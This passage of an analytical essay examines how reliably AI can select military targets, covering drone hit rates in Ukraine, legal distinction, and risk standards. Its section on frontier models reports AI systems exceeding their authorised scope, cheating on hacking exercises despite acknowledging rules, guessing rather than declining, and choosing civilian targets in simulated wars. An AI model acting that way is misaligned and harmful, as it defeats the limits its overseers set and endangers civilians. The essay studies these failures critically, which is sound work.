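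Van Woerden and colleagues also gave one version extra training on military vehicles, adjusting only its final layer. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 56% to 88%. In simulated snow, it kept an average of 36% of its clear-picture accuracy across all levels of cover, compared with 54% before the training. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the training and 32% after. The training therefore barely helped in snow, but a buyer who saw only the results for clear pictures would have expected a gain of 32 points. The grey specks used as snow are a crude imitation of weather, and the team ran each test only once, so small differences mean little.

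Camouflage made a detector much less accurate in another TNO experiment. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on photographs of seven of those kinds, some uncamouflaged and 303 with foliage, nets or special camouflage sheeting. They measured its performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both correct labels and accurately placed boxes around the vehicles. The detector scored 86.6 on the uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones.

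Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering a bit less than half of what the detector had lost, and did not lower the score on other vehicles. Drawing black bars across the training photographs instead raised the score to 62.6. The result is encouraging, but the team knew which kinds of camouflage to prepare for, and an enemy can choose others. The photographs were also mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were easy to find. The hard part was telling one type from another, which matters if, for example, one's own side drives Leopards and the enemy drives T-90s.

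Both TNO teams distinguished military vehicles only from one another. Neither included a class of buses, tractors or civilian lorries, so their results can't provide the false-alarm rate used in the base-rate formula.

Some standard tests are much easier than real use. For MSTAR, a widely used set of radar images of military vehicles, researchers usually train software on images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. This two-degree change shows little about how the software would handle a change as large as the Air Force's switch from a slanting view to an overhead one. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) also uses harder versions, with test images at 30 and 45 degrees or with different variants of the same vehicle. Recent methods score so highly on the classic radar benchmarks that, according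 to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, these benchmarks have little left to measure.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) contrasts AI failures with those of mechanical systems, which are typically predictable and repeatable. An engineer can estimate when a bearing will wear out, but it is harder to predict which combination of light, angle and background will make a classifier mistake a tractor for a tank. Testers can still find many of these combinations by looking for them.

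### Hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine has by far the most combat experience with AI guidance. Usually, a pilot flies the drone to the target area, puts a cursor on a vehicle or building and hands over control. The software then steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. These weapons are semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the target. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one guidance module, Underdog, which could lock on from 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. Its maker had supplied more than 50,000 by the end of that year.

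The most widely quoted claim about hit rates comes from CSIS, which found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, so this is an informed estimate rather than a measurement. A strike may also count as a success without hitting an exact point, because Ukrainian forces expect such a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius".

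Other figures come from weaker or more unusual sources. DroneXL (2026) reports that the "over 70%" direct-hit rate for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, appears in a sales pamphlet. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* attributes a rate above 80% for the Hornet, another AI drone that Ukraine uses, to a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian equipment. A Russian source has no obvious reason to exaggerate the drone's performance, but it also can't easily count the drones that missed.

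Results on a test range can differ greatly from those at the front. UNITED24 Media reported that the HX-2 hit its target in all 17 launches at a German training area. German newspapers had quoted Ukrainian soldiers who said that many HX-2s crashed soon after take-off and that few hit anything. Its maker, Helsing, disputed those reports and later told DW that the drone had not flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment. On the mission DW watched, the motor at first failed to start, and then cloud made navigation so difficult that the crew gave up. They hit a truck on a later flight in better weather. A sergeant in the same unit said that the older HF-1 had hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk after a poor start.

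*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a more orderly trial in 2026. Drones from seven manufacturers had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits, and six of the seven passed. The test was a sensible way to weed out products that don't work, but a drone with only a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt would have an even chance of passing.

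Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Their account may still be consistent with the CSIS figures, because the 10–20% baseline includes inexperienced pilots and drones that lost their signal. Software can therefore do better than the average pilot under jamming but worse than a skilled pilot with a clear link.

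None of these hit rates measures unintended engagements. A hit rate is hits divided by attempts, so it doesn't record where the misses landed or who was near the hits. It also doesn't measure whether the target was the right one. When a pilot puts the cursor on a truck, a hit shows that the software can follow a truck, but it would follow a school bus equally well. During one Underdog test, the pilot turned the drone's camera towards the van he was sitting in, and the software briefly gave him the option to lock on to it.

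To measure unintended engagements, testers would have to let the software select targets itself. They could fly the weapon over farms and roads with buses, tractors and lorries but no valid targets, and count its attempted attacks. The Ukrainian ministry mentions no such test in its account of its trial, which is reasonable because a person selects that product's targets.

The gap matters more for drones that look for their own targets. A weapons expert at the defence analysis firm Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them (quoted in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, based on a BBC report). Their software has learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. But recent attacks have targeted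 supply vehicles, which are much easier to confuse with civilian traffic than tanks are. A success rate above 80%, even if accurate, would not measure how often a Hornet attacks the wrong lorry.

Manufacturers disagree about how well the software handles concealment. CSIS reports that AI helps to counter camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye, provided engineers keep updating it. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". His estimate deserves some weight because it reflects badly on a product he sells. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to an operator to protect civilians.

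### Recognising an object and judging its status

Even perfect recognition does not establish an object's legal status, as the ICRC's example of the bus showed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab in southern Iran and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Air Force Times reports that former military officials blamed outdated data that people had supplied, not AI. The Decoder describes later reporting that pointed to failures in the target databases. The missile seems to have gone exactly where its operators sent it. An onboard camera might have confirmed that it had reached the intended building, but might not have shown that the building was a school, because a school can look much like an office block from above.

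The problem is worse with people because their status depends on what they are doing. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the treaty wording, which protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A classifier could learn to spot a person carrying a rifle, but the same picture could show a fighter, a farmer guarding a herd or a villager who has just picked the weapon up off the road.

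A soldier who surrenders becomes protected within seconds but is still wearing the same uniform. Raised arms can signal surrender, but someone about to throw a grenade may also raise an arm. A medic's red cross armband may cover only a few pixels or be hidden by mud, and the medic may lawfully carry a weapon for self-defence. Many fighters wear no uniform and move among civilians, as the ICRC has noted on its law and policy blog. In another post there, the ICRC (2024) published a warning that biased training data could lead AI to treat all civilian men as combatants.

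More data would not easily help a weapon recognise when a person is taking a direct part in hostilities. Engineers can train and test a tank detector because people can agree on whether a photograph shows a T-72. They can't label a photograph of a person's actions with the same confidence, because the right label depends on what the person intended and on what happened before and after. Without reliable labels, engineers can't build a reliable test set, so they can't calculate the false-alarm rate.

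*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics draw the wrong conclusion from such weaknesses because they misread the legal ban on indiscriminate attacks and attacks directed at civilians, define autonomous weapons too broadly, and overlook how armies develop and use them. This argument is persuasive for some weapons. A commander who sends the example drone against tanks in an evacuated stretch of open country can obey the law even though the drone has no category for civilians. The argument is much less persuasive for a weapon that targets infantry in a town where civilians still live, because the commander can't determine in advance who is a lawful target.

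## How frontier AI models behave when they make the decisions

A frontier model in charge of a weapon could mistake a tractor for a tank, as an image classifier can. Unlike a classifier, it could also decide that the bridge behind the tank would be a better target, so it might recognise every object correctly and still choose badly. Researchers have studied such choices through factual quizzes, office work, hacking exercises and simulated wars, each of which resembles a battlefield only in some respects.

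### Why the same model can decide differently

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next piece, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model controlling the example drone gives "hold fire" a probability of 98% and "attack" 2%. In identical circumstances it would attack about once in every 50 trials, and someone who watched ten trials would probably see no attack.

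Engineers can remove the random draw by making the software always take the most likely option. The model should then make the same choice whenever the input is exactly the same, but no two camera images of a real field are identical. If the most likely option is wrong, every drone in the fleet that gets the same input makes the same mistake.

A test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives some idea of how consistent current models are. The model had to answer questions from spreadsheets and reports, and it got 62.5% of them right on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model could score about that by answering every question correctly 91% of the time and erring at random, or by always getting the same five-eighths right and always failing the rest. Commanders could learn which tasks to keep away from the consistent model,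 but they would have no warning of random errors.

Performance also depends on the software that connects a model to its task. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, when it ran inside a proprietary software layer. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. An army therefore can't assume that a model's published score applies to a weapon with different instructions, tools and memory.

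Long tasks add another source of variation. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and keeping notes. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that each of an agent's outputs becomes the input to the next step. If every step is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a 50-step plan goes entirely right only about 60% of the time. An agent that keeps its memory between missions also becomes slightly different from the system that testers examined, even if nobody updates it.

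An update can improve a model overall and still make it worse at some tasks. In September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model scored six points higher on the firm's overall index, but it scored lower on one coding test (68%, down from 72%) and on a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. If a weapon depended on a skill that got worse, the update would make the weapon less reliable.

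### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that lacks the information to answer a question can decline or make up an answer. In a weapon, declining would mean holding fire or asking a person. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering to measure how prone models are to making up answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions answered wrongly, rather than declined or partially answered, among those the model didn't answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

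In the version of the test introduced in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates of guessing when they couldn't answer, at 4% and 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable's was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which means it guessed on more than two-thirds of those it couldn't answer. Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

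So the model that gave more correct answers was also more than four times as likely to give a wrong one. An army that chose by accuracy would pick Fable. For a drone hunting vehicles near a village, Carbon's tendency to decline looks more valuable, since a wrong answer could kill somebody and a refusal usually means only a missed opportunity. On a ship under missile attack, Fable might be the better choice, for the same reason that a low firing threshold makes sense there.

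These rates depend heavily on the test. The Next Web (2026) gives OpenAI's own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra as 4.2%, whereas Artificial Analysis measured 51%. Both figures concern what a model can state, not how often it would guess whether a column of lorries is carrying ammunition or flour. A model that readily declines to answer when it can't recall a court case may still be overconfident about a blurred shape at the edge of a wood. Researchers would have to test that separately, with sensor data.

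### Going beyond the task

A model may represent a rule correctly in its reasoning but break it to get the task done. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this behaviour in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It defined cheating as any step outside the permitted scope of an exercise or any action that the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model reviewed the full record of each attempt and flagged violations. It may have missed some, so the institute treats the results as lower bounds.

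Britain's safety institute tested frontier AI models on hacking exercises, and every model tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions, then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but made exceptions to them. Hacking rewards unusual routes to a goal, so these exercises may bring out more rule-breaking than other work would. Still, a weapon's orders also set a goal and limits, such as "destroy the armoured vehicles, but do not fire east of the road".

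A model has a particular reason to exceed those limits when its task is impossible. If the tanks left the square an hour ago, the drone can't carry out its orders without stretching them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of roughly this situation, which checks whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

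That is a remarkable improvement, though it may not have lasted. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the version released in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. This is one experienced user's impression of the model in ordinary work, not a result from OpenAI's test. A weapon prone to mission creep could go from attacking fuel lorries to attacking the depot, and then the village where the drivers live. Browne and Bailey address this danger when they write that a loitering munition's AI should not "creatively" seek targets outside its authorisation.

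### Models in simulated wars

Researchers have also put language models in command of simulated forces. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run eight nations in a crisis, and several tended to escalate. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. Payne summarises both studies in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) and objects that such experiments typically ask for a single decision or use simplified payoffs, so they miss what happens when players build reputations.

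Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in which two models led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and informed only the side whose action it had replaced.

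| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching strategic nuclear threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model's percentages are out of 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself, so each appearance counts for about seven percentage points. The last column rests on three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice picked an extreme action that the accident rule raised to the maximum.

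The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more informative than the totals. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. If it had been tested only without deadlines, it would have seemed cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all of those games against other models. Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not fully explain the change. Battlefield decisions often have deadlines, so how a model behaves in tests without them may be a poor guide to how it behaves in combat.

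Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The models' stated doubts didn't restrain them much. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it moved to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. A safeguard that relies on a model expressing uncertainty could fail because the model might express it and attack anyway.

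The game's design probably accounts for some of this. It had winners and losers and encouraged bluffing, and one of the leaders was instructed to be unpredictable. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, but the game allowed players to mislead rivals, so this isn't evidence that a model would mislead its own commander. No people played the same game for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three.

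*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tests decisions closer to those a targeting system would make. In each simulation, the same model controlled all six nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of those actions were strikes, including five on plainly civilian targets such as a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. The study ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1.

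LLaMA chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.5 such choices per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. These averages are rough. Gemini's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.7, and only the difference between Gemini and LLaMA is statistically significant.

Six nations with three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, so LLaMA's 3.5 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of the possible total, and Gemini's are less than 0.4%. A tester who sampled a few dozen decisions could easily have seen no violation from either model. Yet over a whole campaign, at least one unlawful strike occurred in most of LLaMA's simulations and in one out of six of Gemini's.

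The violence also grew over time. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians would die in each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short trial would have understated the violence.

The list described each target in words, so none of these strikes was a case of mistaken identity, and a better camera would not have prevented them. Nobody had ordered the models to attack civilians either, so testing whether they refuse illegal orders would not have caught the problem. Drinkall cautions that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, that the results probably depend on the wording of the scenario, and that there is no human baseline. Human players who knew it was only a game might sometimes have bombed the hospital too.

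### From a text game to a weapon

Payne's percentages can't be used to estimate how often a frontier model would attack the wrong vehicle, because a drone does not choose between surrender and nuclear war. Drinkall's rates can't be used this way either. In both experiments, the models read clean written descriptions and chose moves in a fictional scenario. They might behave more carefully, or less, if their instructions presented the situation as real, and neither experiment shows which.

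A weapon's designers would also narrow the model's choices. They could leave hospitals off the list of permitted targets, confine the drone to its square and have a simpler program block everything else. These limits would prevent many of the failures seen in the simulations. But a person or another system has to label each object before the program can block an attack on it. If an image classifier labels an ambulance as an armoured car, the ambulance goes onto the permitted list, and the frontier model may choose to attack it. The text games leave out this kind of error, so in this respect they are easier than the task in the field.

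The simulations' findings apply most directly to software used at headquarters. A model that combines reports and proposes targets works largely with written descriptions, over many rounds and under time pressure, much as the simulated leaders did. Militaries would probably adapt a model before using it this way. Scale AI's Defense Llama, for instance, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 tuned for military planning. Drinkall thinks the tendencies found in the public models could plausibly survive this tuning, but did not test any military version.

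Experiments with robots offer a better comparison for the drone itself. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. This suggests that a weapon in which a frontier model assigns targets to a simple tracker could work mechanically, but the experiments do not test whether the model chooses targets well.

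The experiments do establish which kinds of failure to look for. Models sometimes pick prohibited options that they have correctly understood, become more violent under a deadline or late in a campaign, and act against doubts they have just expressed. Only trials of a particular weapon could measure how often it would fail in these ways.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Most of the models in these simulations are old, and it would be unfair to judge current ones by GPT-4o. Models have improved quickly since the first of these tests, even on the failures that matter here. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience but still guessed far too often. The next version cut its hallucination rate by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1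 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. GPT-6 Astra brought OpenAI's rate down from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by four points, so the improvement didn't come from declining more questions it could have answered correctly.

These figures give some support to the view that frontier models will be fit for weapons within a few years, because they show that guessing can fall a long way in a single generation. But the failures were very common to begin with, and cutting a failure rate from 92% to 51% doesn't guarantee that it can later be cut from one in 1,000 decisions to one in 100,000.

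Suppose a model makes a dangerous choice once in 100 decisions. Reaching one in 100,000 would take ten generations if each new generation halved that rate, but three if each cut it to a tenth. Either way, the model's average score would rise from 99% to 99.999%, a gain of less than one percentage point that most benchmarks could hardly detect, so high average scores are compatible with either rate of improvement.

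A result of zero has the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra's 0% for exceeding its scope is excellent, but how much it shows depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test. A model that overstepped once in 200 tasks on average would show no violations in more than three-quarters of 50-task trials.

More capable models may also do more damage each time they fail. The British institute warns that cheating could do more harm even if its rate stays constant, The Decoder reports, because better models could find methods that are harder to detect and more harmful when they work. Armies will also presumably hand more decisions to models they trust more. If a new model makes half as many errors per decision but makes ten times as many decisions, it makes five times as many errors overall.

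Rare failures may well be falling as fast as common ones, or faster. The published tests, with a few hundred questions or 90 simulated wars, are too small to show whether a mistake that happens once in 10,000 decisions is becoming rarer.

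## How low the error rate would have to be

Neither Amodei nor Directive 3000.09 gives a figure for how often an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong thing. Weapons engineers have used numerical limits on other dangers for decades, but few of those limits apply easily to a machine that picks its own targets.

### Limits for fuzes and cluster munitions

A fuze sets off the explosive in a munition. It has to stay inert while soldiers carry and load it, then arm once it is far enough away from them. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older revision of the US fuze standard, allows at most one failure in a million fuzes before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. The limits loosen as the munition moves away from the people who fired it. According to slides presented to the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, at most one fuze in 10,000 may arm before it leaves the launch tube, and at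 most one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance.

Engineers can achieve a failure rate of one in a million because a fuze has at least two safety features that respond to different physical events, such as the shock of launch and the spin of a shell. If each feature fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million times. A second image classifier would help a drone much less, because two classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to mistake the same tractor for a tank.

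The fuze limits exist to protect friendly forces, and they stop applying once those forces no longer need protection. The example drone would begin its search only after that point.

Some of these figures have less scientific basis than they appear to. For example, a bomb must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the aircraft that released it. Engineers who looked for the origin of that limit told the NDIA that it supposedly came from a lost 1973 letter about Vietnam, and that no documents survived from the decision to adopt it in 1978.

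Cluster munitions offer a closer precedent, because the limit on duds was meant to protect civilians and applied to failures after launch. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped that requirement in 2017, as the deadline approached, which shows that a fixed limit holds only if the military is willing to give up weapons that miss it.

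### The Pentagon's risk table

The general American framework is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers use it to rate each hazard by how severe an accident could be and how likely it is. The worst of the four severity categories, "catastrophic", covers any accident that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. The mildest covers injuries that don't cause anyone to miss a day of work. The table shows the ratings for a hazard that could kill, with the Department's example figures for each probability level.

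| Probability level | Chance of an accident | Risk level if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |

A hazard that could kill somebody therefore never rates as Low unless the designers remove it altogether. But even a weapon with a High rating is allowed if an official with enough authority accepts the risk, and the Department defines "acceptable" as whatever that official will accept without further precautions. The severity scale also stops at one death, so a drone that might kill a lorry driver gets the same severity rating as one that might kill a busload of people.

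The Department amended the standard in September 2023 to cover harm to civilians during combat. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the aim was to make safety reviews consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. Hales lists no changes to the risk tables. By 2024 reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to slides shown to the NDIA, but had not yet decided whether to write a successor, 882F. A Department of the Air Force safety supplement from May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still refers to 882E.

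The Department of Defense treats software separately because it accepts that engineers can rarely work out the probability that a software function will fail, and that past data can't supply it. Engineers instead rank software by how much control it has and how much harm it could do. The top category of control, "autonomous", covers software that controls dangerous hardware when no person or other system can detect a fault and safely step in. This differs slightly from the Directive's use of the word, since a ship's gun that a sailor supervises could fall into the software category if the sailor has too little time to react.

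For autonomous software that could kill, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this work, they must record a High risk, and the programme's manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. These tasks are sensible, but engineers can complete them all without producing an error rate. They also learn little from a classifier's code about which tractors it will attack, because that depends mostly on millions of numbers the classifier has learned from pictures.

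A more useful convention comes from fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of all its possible causes. According to slides presented to the NDIA, engineers traditionally set the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis justifies a lower figure. For the example drone, they would assume that the software picks the wrong vehicle and then ask what else would prevent the attack.

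### What to count

The Department does not specify what the number of errors should be divided by to calculate an error rate. Its examples include missile firings, flight hours, years of service and the life of one item.

Suppose an army has a reusable version of the example drone, which drops small bombs and flies home. Over 1,000 half-hour sorties, the drones check 100,000 vehicles and make 200 attacks, four of which are unintended engagements.

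| Counted per | Rate | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle checked | 0.004% | Remote | Serious |
| Sortie | 0.4% | Occasional | High |
| Attack | 2% | Probable | High |
| Life of a drone that flies 100 sorties | 33% | Frequent | High |

The last row gives the chance that a drone makes at least one such mistake in its life. All four rows describe the same drones, but a manufacturer who counts per vehicle gets a lower risk level. A buyer with a limit of 1% would accept the drones if the limit applied to sorties and reject them if it applied to attacks. The drones average one unintended engagement every 125 flight hours, and the army could improve that figure by flying more patrols over empty desert.

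A commander deciding whether to launch needs the error rate per sortie for that particular area. The rate per attack is better for comparing drones with soldiers, because most sorties and most patrols involve no attack. Neither rate is much use without the total number of attacks the army plans to make.

The acceptable error rate also depends on how long the weapon searches. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) compares two anti-radar weapons that could use the same seeker. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen, whereas the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If the seeker had a 0.01% chance each minute of locking onto something it shouldn't, it would do so in about 0.05% of HARM launches and 1.5% of Harpy launches. To meet the same limit per launch, the Harpy's seeker would need an error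 rate per minute about 30 times lower than the HARM's.

### Soldiers as the yardstick

Suppose trained soldiers in some setting attack the wrong vehicle twice in every 100 attacks, and a drone does so 1.5 times. The drone would meet a rule requiring it to be as good as a trained soldier, and also one requiring it to be better. British safety engineers usually ask instead for risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. If a cheap second camera would cut the drone's errors to 0.5 per 100 attacks, the drone fails this test until it has one. Even with the camera, its error rate would exceed a fixed limit of one error per 1,000 attacks.

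The Department of Defense comes closest to the British approach. It wants risk reduced to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". That wording is looser, because a tight schedule could justify leaving the camera off.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for comparing weapons with soldiers in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, his main point is that soldiers commit war crimes with frightening frequency, so a weapon needs only to behave better than the average soldier. Robots don't panic or want revenge. An army can accept losing one, so a robot at a checkpoint can wait to see whether an approaching car stops. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) also challenges the idea that machines could never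 obey the laws of war because they lack human understanding and compassion.

Arkin is right that removing fear and anger would prevent some unlawful killings, but many wrongful attacks have other causes. A classifier with no emotions can still mistake a tractor for a tank, and the language models in Drinkall's simulated wars selected hospitals and refugee camps as targets with no motive of revenge.

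The average soldier may also be too low a standard. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) proposes that an autonomous weapon should obey the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop, such as a piloted drone. That is probably a harder test, because a drone crew is out of danger and can often watch a target for a long time before firing. The fairest comparison is with whatever the army would otherwise do. If jamming rules out piloted drones, the alternative might be no attack at all, or an artillery barrage, which could be worse for civilians than either a piloted drone or an autonomous weapon.

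Data on soldiers' errors are poor. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, but that share can't be converted into an error rate because nobody recorded how often soldiers correctly held their fire. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which included questions about their treatment of civilians. Such a survey can show that abuse is common, but not how often soldiers aiming at a vehicle shoot at the wrong one. The Pentagon's figures for Maven compare human analysts with software at the same task, and the humans did better, but they were identifying objects, not deciding whether to fire.

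Armies could get a better estimate by giving soldiers and software the same vehicles to identify under the same time limit. No trial reproduces the fear of being shot, so soldiers would probably do better in the trial than in battle, and a standard based on their results would then be too strict for the machine.

Error rates also have to be compared in the same settings. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of rifles, which jam less often in a temperate forest than in a sandy desert. A difference in settings can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the drone attacks the wrong thing 2% of the time in open country and 10% in towns, while soldiers do so 1% and 5% of the time. The drone's error rate is twice the soldiers' in both places. But if 900 of its 1,000 attacks are in open country and 800 of the soldiers' 1,000 attacks are in towns, the drone makes 28 mistakes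 and the soldiers make 42. An army that published only the totals could truthfully report that the drone had the lower error rate.

### Who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, take their approach from civil engineering. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance level, not to withstand every conceivable flood. The tolerance level is how reliable the bridge must be, given its cost, its value, the harm a collapse would do and who would suffer it. For an autonomous weapon, it would specify how reliably the weapon must attack only legitimate targets.

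An autonomous weapon spares the soldiers of the country that uses it but exposes the other country's civilians to the risk of its mistakes without their consent. Simpson and Müller argue that the tolerance level can still be above zero, because those civilians are already in danger from ordinary armies. They compare the weapon to a dam above a village that often floods. The dam adds the risk that it will burst, but the villagers are better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

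They therefore set two conditions, and the stricter one applies. A force that includes the weapon must pose less risk to the other side's civilians than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. The first condition adds requirements that Arkin's standard lacks. An army couldn't justify the weapon by the soldiers it would save if foreign civilians were in more danger. The condition also covers the risk from the whole campaign. If a drone makes half as many mistakes per attack as soldiers do, but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, mistaken attacks rise by half and the drone fails the condition.

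Simpson and Müller also think a lower average risk is not enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another leaves 11 deaths but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. The second policy saves more lives but is hard to justify to the million people who are worse off.

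Autonomous weapons could easily create a group like that. A drone might make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but almost always take one make of tractor for an armoured vehicle, which would put anyone driving that tractor in more danger than before. Simpson and Müller don't consider this case because they treat the other side's civilians as a single group, but their reasoning implies that a weapon should meet a limit for each common type of civilian vehicle as well as an overall one.

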